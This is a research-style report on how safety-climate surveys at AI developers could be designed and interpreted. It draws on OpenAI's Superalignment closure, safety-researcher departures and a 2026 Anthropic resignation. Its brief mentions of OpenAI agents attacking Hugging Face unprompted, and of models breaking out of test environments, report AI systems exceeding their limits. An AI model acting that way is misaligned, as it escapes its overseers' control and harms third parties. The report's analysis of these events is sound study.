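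The original announcement only partly supports Altman. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but it pledged the computing power to aligning superintelligent AI and described its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as additional to that. Counting all safety work towards the 20% makes the pledge much easier to keep. The four years run until July 2027, so nobody could have shown by May 2024 that OpenAI had broken its literal promise. For a survey of safety climate, though, it matters more that the team kept asking for computing power and not getting it.

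### The closure and the new committee

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike followed within hours. On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time".

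OpenAI then reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people according to Kahn. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said this change had begun "weeks ago".

On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on it with three other directors and five of the company's technical and policy experts. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described Altman as leading a new team with the same task as the one he had just dismantled.

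That September, Altman left the committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to delay a release. The committee gained power over launches, but it did not replace the research that the Superalignment team had done. A valid survey might therefore have shown more trust in oversight that autumn but no recovery in the score for resources.

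### Lost priority or better organization

The strongest evidence that long-term safety research had lost priority is the shortage of computing power. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for computing power. The closure also combined restructuring with departures. In the Norwegian oil industry, staff who had been through both kinds of change had the lowest safety climate scores.

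There is also a reasonable case for the reorganization. Several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier and have more say in fixing them. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, according to Axios. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and influence over decisions.

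A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* raises the possibility that people file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. Researchers may therefore have to establish whether a closure happened before predicting its effects.

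In the Superalignment case, the evidence suggests a loss of priority, at least for research on future systems. The team was short of computing power before the reorganization, and changing whom the researchers reported to would not by itself give them more. But most of this evidence comes from people close to the team, and little is publicly known about what the reassigned researchers achieved afterwards.

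Both accounts could also be partly right. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make later ones safe. Safety work on current models could have improved while research on superintelligence suffered. A survey that asked only about "safety" would have mixed the two, so it would have needed separate statements, such as:

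- *Research on the risks of future AI systems gets enough computing power.*
- *Safety researchers can influence the design of the models we are building now.*

If priority was lost, agreement with the first statement should fall. If the integration worked, agreement with the second should rise.

### When did the decline begin?

By Leike's account, the decline took place "over the past years," which means it began before the team existed. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, so in practice the team lost his influence six months before he resigned. The change may therefore have been nearly complete when outsiders learned of it in May 2024.

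Comparing average survey scores from before and after the closure could mislead researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that OpenAI surveyed its staff every quarter, and the average score for resources was 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 before the closure, then 3.6 and 3.5 after it. The average across quarters fell by 0.3 points, from 3.85 to 3.55. But the score had already been falling by 0.1 points a quarter and kept falling at the same rate after the closure, so these figures show no added effect from the closure.

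The survey would still be sound, because it would have registered the shortage as it developed, months before it was in the news. Researchers who had predicted a sudden drop in May might wrongly reject the survey instead of their assumption about when the damage occurred.

### Interrupted time series analysis

Interrupted time series analysis is a method for separating the effect of an event from an earlier trend. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. The paper uses 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. It uses the trend before the ban to estimate what admissions would have been without it, and actual admissions after the ban were about 11% lower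 than this estimate.

For the survey, the basic equation is:

score = a + b × T + c × X + d × T × X

T is time in quarters, counted from the first survey after the closure, so the six surveys run from T = −4 to T = 1. X is 0 before the closure and 1 after it. The other letters are the quantities to estimate:

- a is the score that the old trend predicts for the first survey after the closure.
- b is the old trend, in points per quarter.
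- c is the change of level, a jump that appears at the first survey after the closure.
- d is the change of slope, which makes later scores fall or rise faster than before.

In the example, a is 3.6, b is −0.1, and c and d are both zero. The table keeps the same four scores from before the closure and shows what other scores after it would mean.

| Two scores after the closure | Change in average | Change of level | Change of slope |
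|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 3.5 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4, 3.3 | −0.50 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3.6, 3.3 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3.7, 3.7 | −0.15 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

In the last row, the decline has stopped, which would be good news for OpenAI's reorganization, but the averages still show a fall.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide before the analysis whether they expect a change in level, slope or both, and whether they expect it to be immediate or delayed. Researchers who instead choose the pattern that best fits the scores are more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

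One survey before the event and one after are not enough for this analysis, because two scores cannot determine four quantities. In the example, the measured fall could be anywhere from 0.1 points (3.7 to 3.6) to 0.5 points (4.0 to 3.5), depending on which quarters were surveyed. Researchers could not tell from either result whether the score had dropped suddenly or declined steadily.

Six surveys are better but still few. If 250 people answer each one, with a standard deviation of 0.8, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. A trend fitted to four such averages is also uncertain, so the first score after the closure would have to differ from the trend by about 0.15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, assuming independent errors.

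*Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices* describes a simpler calculation that suits short series. It averages the changes between consecutive scores before the event and removes that trend from the whole series. The estimated trend depends only on the first and last scores before the event, because the scores in between cancel out. If the first survey had happened to give 3.7 instead of 4.0, the estimated trend would be zero, and researchers would attribute the later decline to the closure.

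*Interrupted Time Series*, a chapter in an online textbook, recommends at least eight surveys before the event and eight after. With quarterly surveys, the baseline would have had to start in mid-2022, a year before the Superalignment team existed. Even with monthly surveys, it would have had to start in October 2023, just before the board crisis. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no fixed minimum and warn that older data can mislead if the trend has since changed, as it may have in November 2023.

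MATILDA's *Interrupted time series model*, a guide from Utrecht University, emphasizes that the method also requires a known date for the interruption. For the Superalignment team, researchers could justify using the date of the board crisis, the start of the integration or the announcement on 17 May. They could also use change-point analysis to look for when the scores shifted, but a date found this way cannot also count as a successful prediction.

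A quarterly survey could not have separated the effects of the closure from those of two other events around the same time. In the week of the closure, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing their equity if they criticized OpenAI, and OpenAI formed the new committee 11 days after Leike's posts. The score for resources would have been the most reliable measure of the closure's effects, because neither exit agreements nor a committee changes how much computing power researchers have.

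### Who should notice

The team's members should have been the first to notice the shortage of resources, because their requests were being rejected. Their scores for resources should therefore have fallen gradually, perhaps from 2023. By May 2024 those scores may have been so low that the closure could hardly reduce them further. With about 25 members, the team was also too small to change a company-wide average much.

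Most other employees had less reason to know about the shortage until Leike and the press described it. Their scores could validly have dropped all at once in May, even though the shortage was months old. A gradual decline in the team's scores and a sudden drop in everyone else's would match what each group knew at the time. But the team's mood had probably worsened gradually too, so researchers would still need a comparison, such as satisfaction with pay, to check whether mood explained the decline.

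Researchers who worked with the team, or whose groups took in its members, could best judge OpenAI's account that it was integrating the team into its other research. If the integration worked, they should have reported over the following months that they were getting safety expertise earlier and that it influenced more decisions. They would also have seen if the former members had simply moved to product work.

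Anyone surveying staff after the closure would have to ask whether they had belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it during the past year, because their current team would no longer show this. There were only about 25 former members, and some might soon leave, so even an average could reveal how individuals had answered. An outside body could hold the answers and publish only whether the group's score had risen, fallen or stayed within a range fixed in advance.

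## Waves of safety researcher departures since 2024

Many safety researchers have left OpenAI since 2024, including the leaders of its Superalignment team, and some have left Anthropic. People who leave stop answering the company's surveys, which causes a problem that a board crisis or a reorganization need not. If they were the company's harshest critics, the average score rises when they go.

### Who left and what they said

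Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were left, Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI*. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo said that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up".

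OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's numbers. Goldman names eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike, so the total of 14 depends partly on one critic's account. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

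In October 2024 Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI, and the company closed the AGI Readiness team he had led. Brundage wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish, according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. NBC DFW reported that his team's members would move to other teams and that OpenAI fully supported his decision. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards and told colleagues that, with him and the team gone, working outside the company seemed a better way to pursue safe AGI.

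Two people resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people who had confided in it. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, not just AI, and that he wanted to write and study poetry (Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*). He also wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. According to tfa.ph's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*, the tech news site Platformer reported that week that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

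The two companies each had one prominent safety-related resignation, for different reasons, although the press called this a wave. Neither resignation would help a researcher much in deciding how a company-wide score should move.

On 8 October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave all frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that safety work inside them is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and wrote that it lacked people.

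### How many departures are normal

People often leave AI companies for better pay, a new start-up or more interesting research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former Google DeepMind staff gave all of these reasons, along with falling morale. A run of safety departures is therefore informative only if it exceeds the usual rate.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports retention rates published by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). Of the staff hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta were still at the company two years later. If OpenAI's staff left at a steady rate, about 18% left each year.

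The data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies from public information, provides a rough check. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 of these people for each one who left, while Anthropic hired 22. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, the number who left in a year would be about 21% of the headcount at the start of the year (97 divided by the net gain of 4.7 people per departure). The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152%, gives 7%.

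At OpenAI's attrition rate of 18% a year, about four people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months. Kokotajlo counted 14 departures by August 2024. Even if the normal rate were twice as high, only seven or eight would have left, so the departures were probably well above normal. But the 18% rate covers all kinds of staff, and people noticed this group because so many had left it. In any large company, the team with the most departures will look alarming.

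The base rate is also less certain than the agreement between 18% and 21% suggests. OODA Loop reports that SignalFire found 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic, about an eighth of Zeki's figure, and 2.18 at OpenAI. SignalFire and Zeki counted different jobs over different periods. None of these figures separates safety researchers from other staff, so a company would need its own records by team to interpret its departures.

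The publicity a resignation receives does not show how often researchers leave. Three resignations, each by one person, drew very different numbers of views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation posts, about 1 million in 48 hours for Sharma's letter, and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

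### How an average rises when critics leave

This invented example uses Kokotajlo's numbers. A safety team has 30 members. On a question about trust in leaders, 14 of them answer 2 and 16 answer 3, for an average of 2.53. The 14 who answered 2 then leave, which raises the average to 3.0 even though nobody has changed their mind.

The other 740 of the company's 770 staff average 4.0, so its overall score rises only from 3.94 to 3.98 after the departures. Researchers who had predicted a fall would see this slight rise and probably conclude that nothing had happened. If 27 of the remaining employees had each lowered their answer by one point in response to the departures, the score would have stayed at 3.94. A flat score can therefore hide both the loss of the critics and a decline among the people who stayed.

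The change in any average has three parts:

change = (S₂ − S₁) + l × (S₁ − L) + j × (J − S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the average scores, before and after the event, of the people who stayed. Leavers averaged L before the event and made up a share l of the first survey. Newcomers averaged J after it and made up a share j of the second. Only S₂ − S₁ measures changes in people's answers, and the rest of the change in the overall average is a composition effect.

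The table applies this formula to the safety team, which starts at 2.53.

| What happens | Changed answers | Leavers | Newcomers | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 critics leave | 0 | +0.47 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 14 newcomers who answer 4 replace them | 0 | +0.47 | +0.47 | 3.47 |
| The same, but those who stayed drop to 2.8 | −0.20 | +0.47 | +0.56 | 3.36 |

In the last row, the team's average rises by 0.83 points even though those who stayed have become more critical.

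The composition effect is more than statistical noise, because safety culture depends on who works at a company. A team that loses 14 experienced critics may have become worse at noticing problems. Its average score still goes up, because the people most likely to give low marks have left.

### Hiring and agreement

The second and third rows assume that newcomers are more positive, which may not be true, but there are certainly many newcomers. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by the board crisis that November, so more than half of the staff had been there for nine months or less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has also been there for only about nine months. If that is right, surveys of Anthropic taken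 a year apart would mostly compare different people.

Newcomers may also have different priorities. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its vision of putting safety at the center.

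The time staff have spent together may affect how much they agree about safety. In *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength*, Beus, Bergman and Payne (2010) used a 2007 survey of 8,790 people at a multinational chemical company to compare average tenure at 80 worksites with the spread of safety climate scores at each site. Scores tended to vary less at sites with longer average tenure (a correlation of −0.24). Once they accounted for age, hazards and the average score, the straight-line relation was no longer significant, but a curved one was. Additional tenure went with a larger gain in agreement at sites where tenure was already long, the opposite of what they had expected.

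They offer two explanations for the link. Colleagues may gradually come to interpret events in the same way, or people who see things differently may leave. The survey took place only once, so it cannot distinguish between the two. The difference matters for an AI developer because the second process makes a climate look more united by removing dissenters. In the invented safety team, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to zero when the critics leave. A researcher who took agreement as a sign of a healthy climate would misread the effect of the departures on both the average and the spread.

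Average tenure at the chemical company's sites was 8.6 years, so the results may not apply to a company where nine months is typical. But they suggest that a fast-growing developer could have an average score without much of a shared climate. Researchers should report both the average and the spread of scores, separately for people who joined before the event and those who joined after it.

### Correcting for who leaves

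The most direct remedy is to compare the same people's answers over time. Employees could create a private code from details that only they know and enter it in each survey, so researchers could match their answers without knowing their names. For the 16 members of the invented team who stayed, this method would correctly show no change.

But a study that surveys the same people repeatedly leaves out anyone who joined after the first survey, and it loses the leavers just when their views matter most. With a median tenure of nine months, at most half of current employees could have answered a survey nine months ago. Nervous staff may also refuse to enter a code that links their responses. Beus and colleagues point out that the ideal long-term test would need worksites that nobody joined or left, and employers cannot force people to stay.

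A company could also survey people as they leave, using the same questions as the regular survey. If all 14 critics answered and still chose 2, researchers could report that leavers averaged 2.0 and those who stayed averaged 3.0, which is far more informative than reporting only that the average rose to 3.0. Leavers may be reluctant to answer honestly if they need a reference or have signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Others may be angrier in their last week than they had been all year. If the survey used codes, researchers could compare leavers' exit answers with their last regular answers from before they decided to go.

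Weighting the answers so that the mix of respondents matches the first survey would remove only about half of the false rise in the company's score. After the 14 leave, researchers could count the 16 remaining safety staff as if they were still 30. The score would then be 3.96, compared with 3.94 before the departures and 3.98 without weighting. Part of the rise remains because the 16 who stayed are counted in place of critics who disagreed with them.

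Reporting the safety team's average separately makes the change much easier to see, since it moves by 0.47 points while the company's moves by 0.04. But separate reporting can expose individuals' answers. Suppose 16 people average 3.0 and one of them resigns. If the other 15 average 3.07 and nobody has changed their answer, a manager can work out that the person who left had answered 2. A rule against reporting averages for groups of fewer than ten would not prevent this.

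An outside body could instead publish the team's results only after at least ten people had joined or left, and round them to the nearest half point. That would protect people better, but delay the results and hide small changes. If a company lost two safety researchers a quarter, the team's results might go unpublished for more than a year.

### Departures as cause and as evidence

Suppose researchers treat a run of resignations as a shock, predict that it will damage safety culture, and then cite the number of resignations as proof that the culture got worse. Their prediction cannot fail, because they count the same resignations as both the shock and the evidence of damage.

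Counting later departures as the outcome only partly solves this. For example, researchers could treat Brundage's exit as the shock, predict in advance how many of his colleagues would resign over the next six months, and compare the actual number with the normal rate. But people may follow a colleague out of friendship. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, describes researchers who leave to start companies as "bringing some of their friends with them". Several people may also resign at once because they can finally sell their shares.

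Departures can also come long after the change that caused them. Kokotajlo started thinking about leaving before the board crisis but stayed until the following April, so a survey from the month before he resigned would have been a poor baseline.

Studies work better when they treat departures as either the shock or the outcome, not both. If departures are the shock, evidence that safety suffered has to come from elsewhere, such as the survey answers of staff who stayed. If they are the outcome, the survey has to come first. A study could then test whether teams with low safety climate scores in January lose more people by July than teams with high scores. This would be a real test of the survey, because the scores might not predict departures. It would require several companies or many teams, since a single safety team provides only one observation.

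### Poor culture or beliefs about AI risk

Some of the researchers left for reasons that concerned their employer. Kokotajlo objected to obstacles to publishing research, Brundage wanted fewer limits on publishing, and Hitzig objected to a specific business decision. The 2024 departures at OpenAI were also more than normal turnover could plausibly explain, and they came from a group that had been short of computing power. Together, these facts are fairly good evidence that safety culture, as those researchers experienced it, was part of why they left.

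Other departures seem to have more to do with the researchers' beliefs about AI. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI risks. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that "this is not about one particular company". Someone with that view might leave even the most careful developer. Sharma's letter is hard to read as a judgment of Anthropic at all.

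The number of safety resignations also depends on how many worried people a company hired. A developer that never employed a safety researcher would have no safety departures, however bad its culture, so comparing raw counts at Anthropic and a company with a tiny safety team would be misleading. The share of safety staff who resign is a better measure, but it still favours companies that hire people who worry less.

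People with strong beliefs about risk don't always leave. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Lichtenberg. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would take their company's place if it stopped. Low turnover may therefore reflect confidence in the company or the belief that leaving would achieve nothing.

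Where researchers go can hint at why they left. A researcher who moves from one frontier developer to another presumably still thinks it is acceptable to build frontier systems, which makes it more likely that they left over a problem with their old employer. One who leaves for a nonprofit may have given up on the whole industry. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, but it attributed some of this to Anthropic being "the hot new startup", and the figure isn't limited to safety researchers.

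A survey could separate the two explanations more directly by asking employees how worried they are about AI risk and how they rate the safety climate before anyone leaves. If leavers had rated the climate lower than equally worried colleagues did, poor culture would be a likely reason. If they had rated it the same but were more worried, their beliefs would be a better explanation. The separation would be imperfect because people who expect a catastrophe may judge the same safety test more harshly.

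The two explanations can also apply to the same person. A former OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that distrust of the company's leaders was an important reason for leaving, but bad safety policies were not. Exit surveys should therefore ask about each dimension separately, as well as about pay, the new job and beliefs about AI.

Bengio's call makes later departures harder to interpret. If many safety researchers follow his advice, resignations could rise at every developer without any becoming less careful, and average safety climate scores could rise as well. A rise in resignations at all the companies in the same months would suggest that the call, or growing fear of AI, was responsible, while a rise at only one would suggest a cause within that company.

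## A public resignation at Anthropic in September 2026

Leike, Kokotajlo and Hitzig criticized OpenAI publicly after resigning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two senior researchers who were staying at the company agreed with him publicly. Their posts suggest that Anthropic's staff feel free to speak but have little confidence that anyone has the risks under control, and a single safety climate score cannot show both.

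### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates the post to Monday, but Huamani's Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), dates it to Tuesday. A copy of the post in Geudens' *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026) is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, it was 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in California, so Tuesday is almost certainly right.

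Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no competitor to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, but did not call it fake. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

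A survey of both companies could check part of this. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff should agree more than OpenAI's that their colleagues understand how dangerous future AI could be, and both groups should doubt that launch dates move when safety tests need more time. But this is one person's comparison, and he had not been at Anthropic long. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives his time there as four months but his start date as July, and mentions critics who put it at six weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no shares whose value he could raise by exaggerating AI's power.

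Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

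Lichtenberg also counts Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton had left for METR in August. That leaves two current employees, the number Huamani gives.

### Anthropic's response and the share listing

Anthropic did not immediately comment but, according to paddo, later gave CBS a statement about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI is increasingly able to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether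 it keeps its safety commitments.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and that its president, Daniela Amodei, emphasized its "safety-first" culture in a speech before trading began. More than 100 protesters in San Francisco, including Coxon, demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Some prominent figures in AI safety had broken with Anthropic in the months before. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers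 he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

These disputes reveal little about the safety climate inside Anthropic, because they are largely between the company and its former allies. Even the people who told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to keep its culture as it grew were mostly former employees.

The listing matters more for the timing of a survey. Employees whose shares now have a public price have a reason to think well of the company, or at least to avoid criticizing it, so a December survey would mix the effects of the listing with those of the resignation. Comparing June with October would avoid the listing but include the July incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. It could also pick up reactions to the dismissals and resignation at OpenAI in October. Surveys in early and late September would isolate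 Coxon's resignation best, though Amodei's essay appeared only four days after it.

### The July statement as a baseline

The closest thing to a baseline is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which AI employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 867 of them named and 267 (24%) anonymous. Of all the entries, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

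Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had all signed by name. Hubinger and Marks had therefore publicly supported having a way to slow AI development weeks before Coxon resigned, so their September posts are weak evidence that his resignation made Anthropic's staff more willing to speak up.

The statement has its own weaknesses as a measure of willingness to speak up. It called for government action and did not accuse any employer of wrongdoing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several co-founders signed it, so employees there needed little courage to sign.

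The share of anonymous signatures at each company might be more informative. The list includes the employers of anonymous signatories, so researchers could compare companies. If 40% of signatories were anonymous at one developer and 10% at another, fear of the employer would be one possible explanation. But people also withhold their names for other reasons, such as avoiding journalists, and the most frightened employees would not have signed at all.

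### Speaking up without confidence

In this invented example, staff rate two statements from 1 to 5 before and after a colleague's public resignation.

| Statement | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| I can say publicly that my employer takes too many risks. | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Our safety methods will be good enough for the models we expect to build next. | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average hides two large changes and can make very different companies look the same. A company whose staff score 2.7 for speaking up and 4.3 for confidence would also average 3.5, although its problem might be that nobody dares to mention what is wrong.

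A valid survey must be able to produce a high score for speaking up and a low score for confidence at the same time, which a survey that measured only mood could hardly do.

But a company with a good safety culture might still score low on confidence, because nobody has a proven plan for superintelligence. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was doing its best and still had no such plan. A survey should therefore have separate questions about whether the company does what it reasonably can and whether that will be enough. Judging by his post, Hubinger would probably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

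The evidence that speaking up is safe at Anthropic is also narrower than it looks. Hubinger and Marks lead teams, and saying that AI is dangerous is close to company policy. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. A junior engineer who wants to delay a particular launch may have to contradict a manager, and two posts by senior researchers are little evidence of how that would go. The survey needs one statement about saying that AI is dangerous and another about asking to delay a launch.

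Marks's remark about seniority would be easy to test by comparing the confidence scores of senior and junior staff. If senior staff were more confident, he might be wrong about his colleagues, or they might be softening their answers even in an anonymous survey, as Coxon said they do when speaking to the press.

A survey could also help explain why people agreed with Coxon so openly. paddo adopts the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", in which people voice a belief they already held privately once enough others have done so. In that case, the score for speaking up should rise while anonymous answers about risk stay the same. Lichtenberg describes instead the "availability cascade" of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Confidence would then fall even in anonymous answers. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade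 can make agreement look much wider than it is, which is a good reason to survey staff who never posted.

### Real change, changed standards and changed meaning

Suppose that the score for safety's priority at Anthropic did fall between June and October. The company might have become less careful, or its staff might have started to expect more. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change in answers to a repeated questionnaire:

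- **Real change**, which they called alpha change. The company treats safety differently, and respondents use the scale as before.
- **Changed standards**, or beta change. Respondents now require more, or less, before they give a 4.
- **Changed meaning**, or gamma change. Respondents now understand "safety" as something else.

Response shift covers changed standards and changed meaning, and both are plausible here. In his essay, Amodei wrote that fully addressing the risks required "even more prudence" than before. An employee who had considered a week of safety tests generous might read this, decide that a week is too short, and rate the same week of tests 3 instead of 4. In June, another employee might have taken "safety" to mean preventing harmful chatbot replies, and in October, keeping control of AI that improves itself. Subtracting one of that employee's ratings from the other would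 make no sense, because they are about different things.

One way to detect changed standards is to ask people in October to rate June again. The measured change then splits into two parts:

October − June = (October − June rated again) + (June rated again − June)

The first bracket is the change judged by October's standard, and the second is how much the standard itself moved. The table applies this to three invented employees who all gave a 4 in June.

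| Employee | October rating | June, rated again in October | Measured change | Change in the company | Change in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

A and B look identical in an ordinary survey. But A thinks the company was no better in June, which means A's standard has changed, while B thinks the company has become worse. C's score is flat even though C believes the company has improved. This could easily happen at Anthropic if outside evaluators made its safety work more thorough while staff were raising their expectations.

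### Problems with looking back

People remember their past opinions badly and tend to reconstruct them from what they think now. A may have forgotten June and assumed things were much the same then as now. The method would then misclassify a real decline as a change of standard.

The wish to appear consistent can distort the answer in either direction. Someone who remembers answering 4 may repeat it to avoid seeming fickle, which hides a change of standard. Someone who believes the company never changes may give June the same rating they just gave October, which hides a real change. After a widely publicized resignation, others may want a story of decline and remember June as better than it was.

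If the survey uses private codes, researchers can check people's memory by asking which number they gave in June and comparing it with their actual answer. Someone who answered 4 but is sure they answered 3 is not a reliable source on what the company was like then. Employees hired since June cannot answer at all, which excludes many people at a fast-growing company and adds to the composition effects of departures.

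Even a perfect memory would not solve every problem, because A may have since learned something new about June. If A found out in September that the company had cut safety tests short in the spring, June would deserve a 3 by A's old standard too. A's first answer would have been mistaken, and neither the company nor A's standard would have changed between the two surveys.

Short fictional cases avoid the need for memory. In both June and October, staff could rate this one:

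*A company finds a flaw in a safety test two days before a launch. It launches on time and repeats the test a week later. How much priority does this company give safety?*

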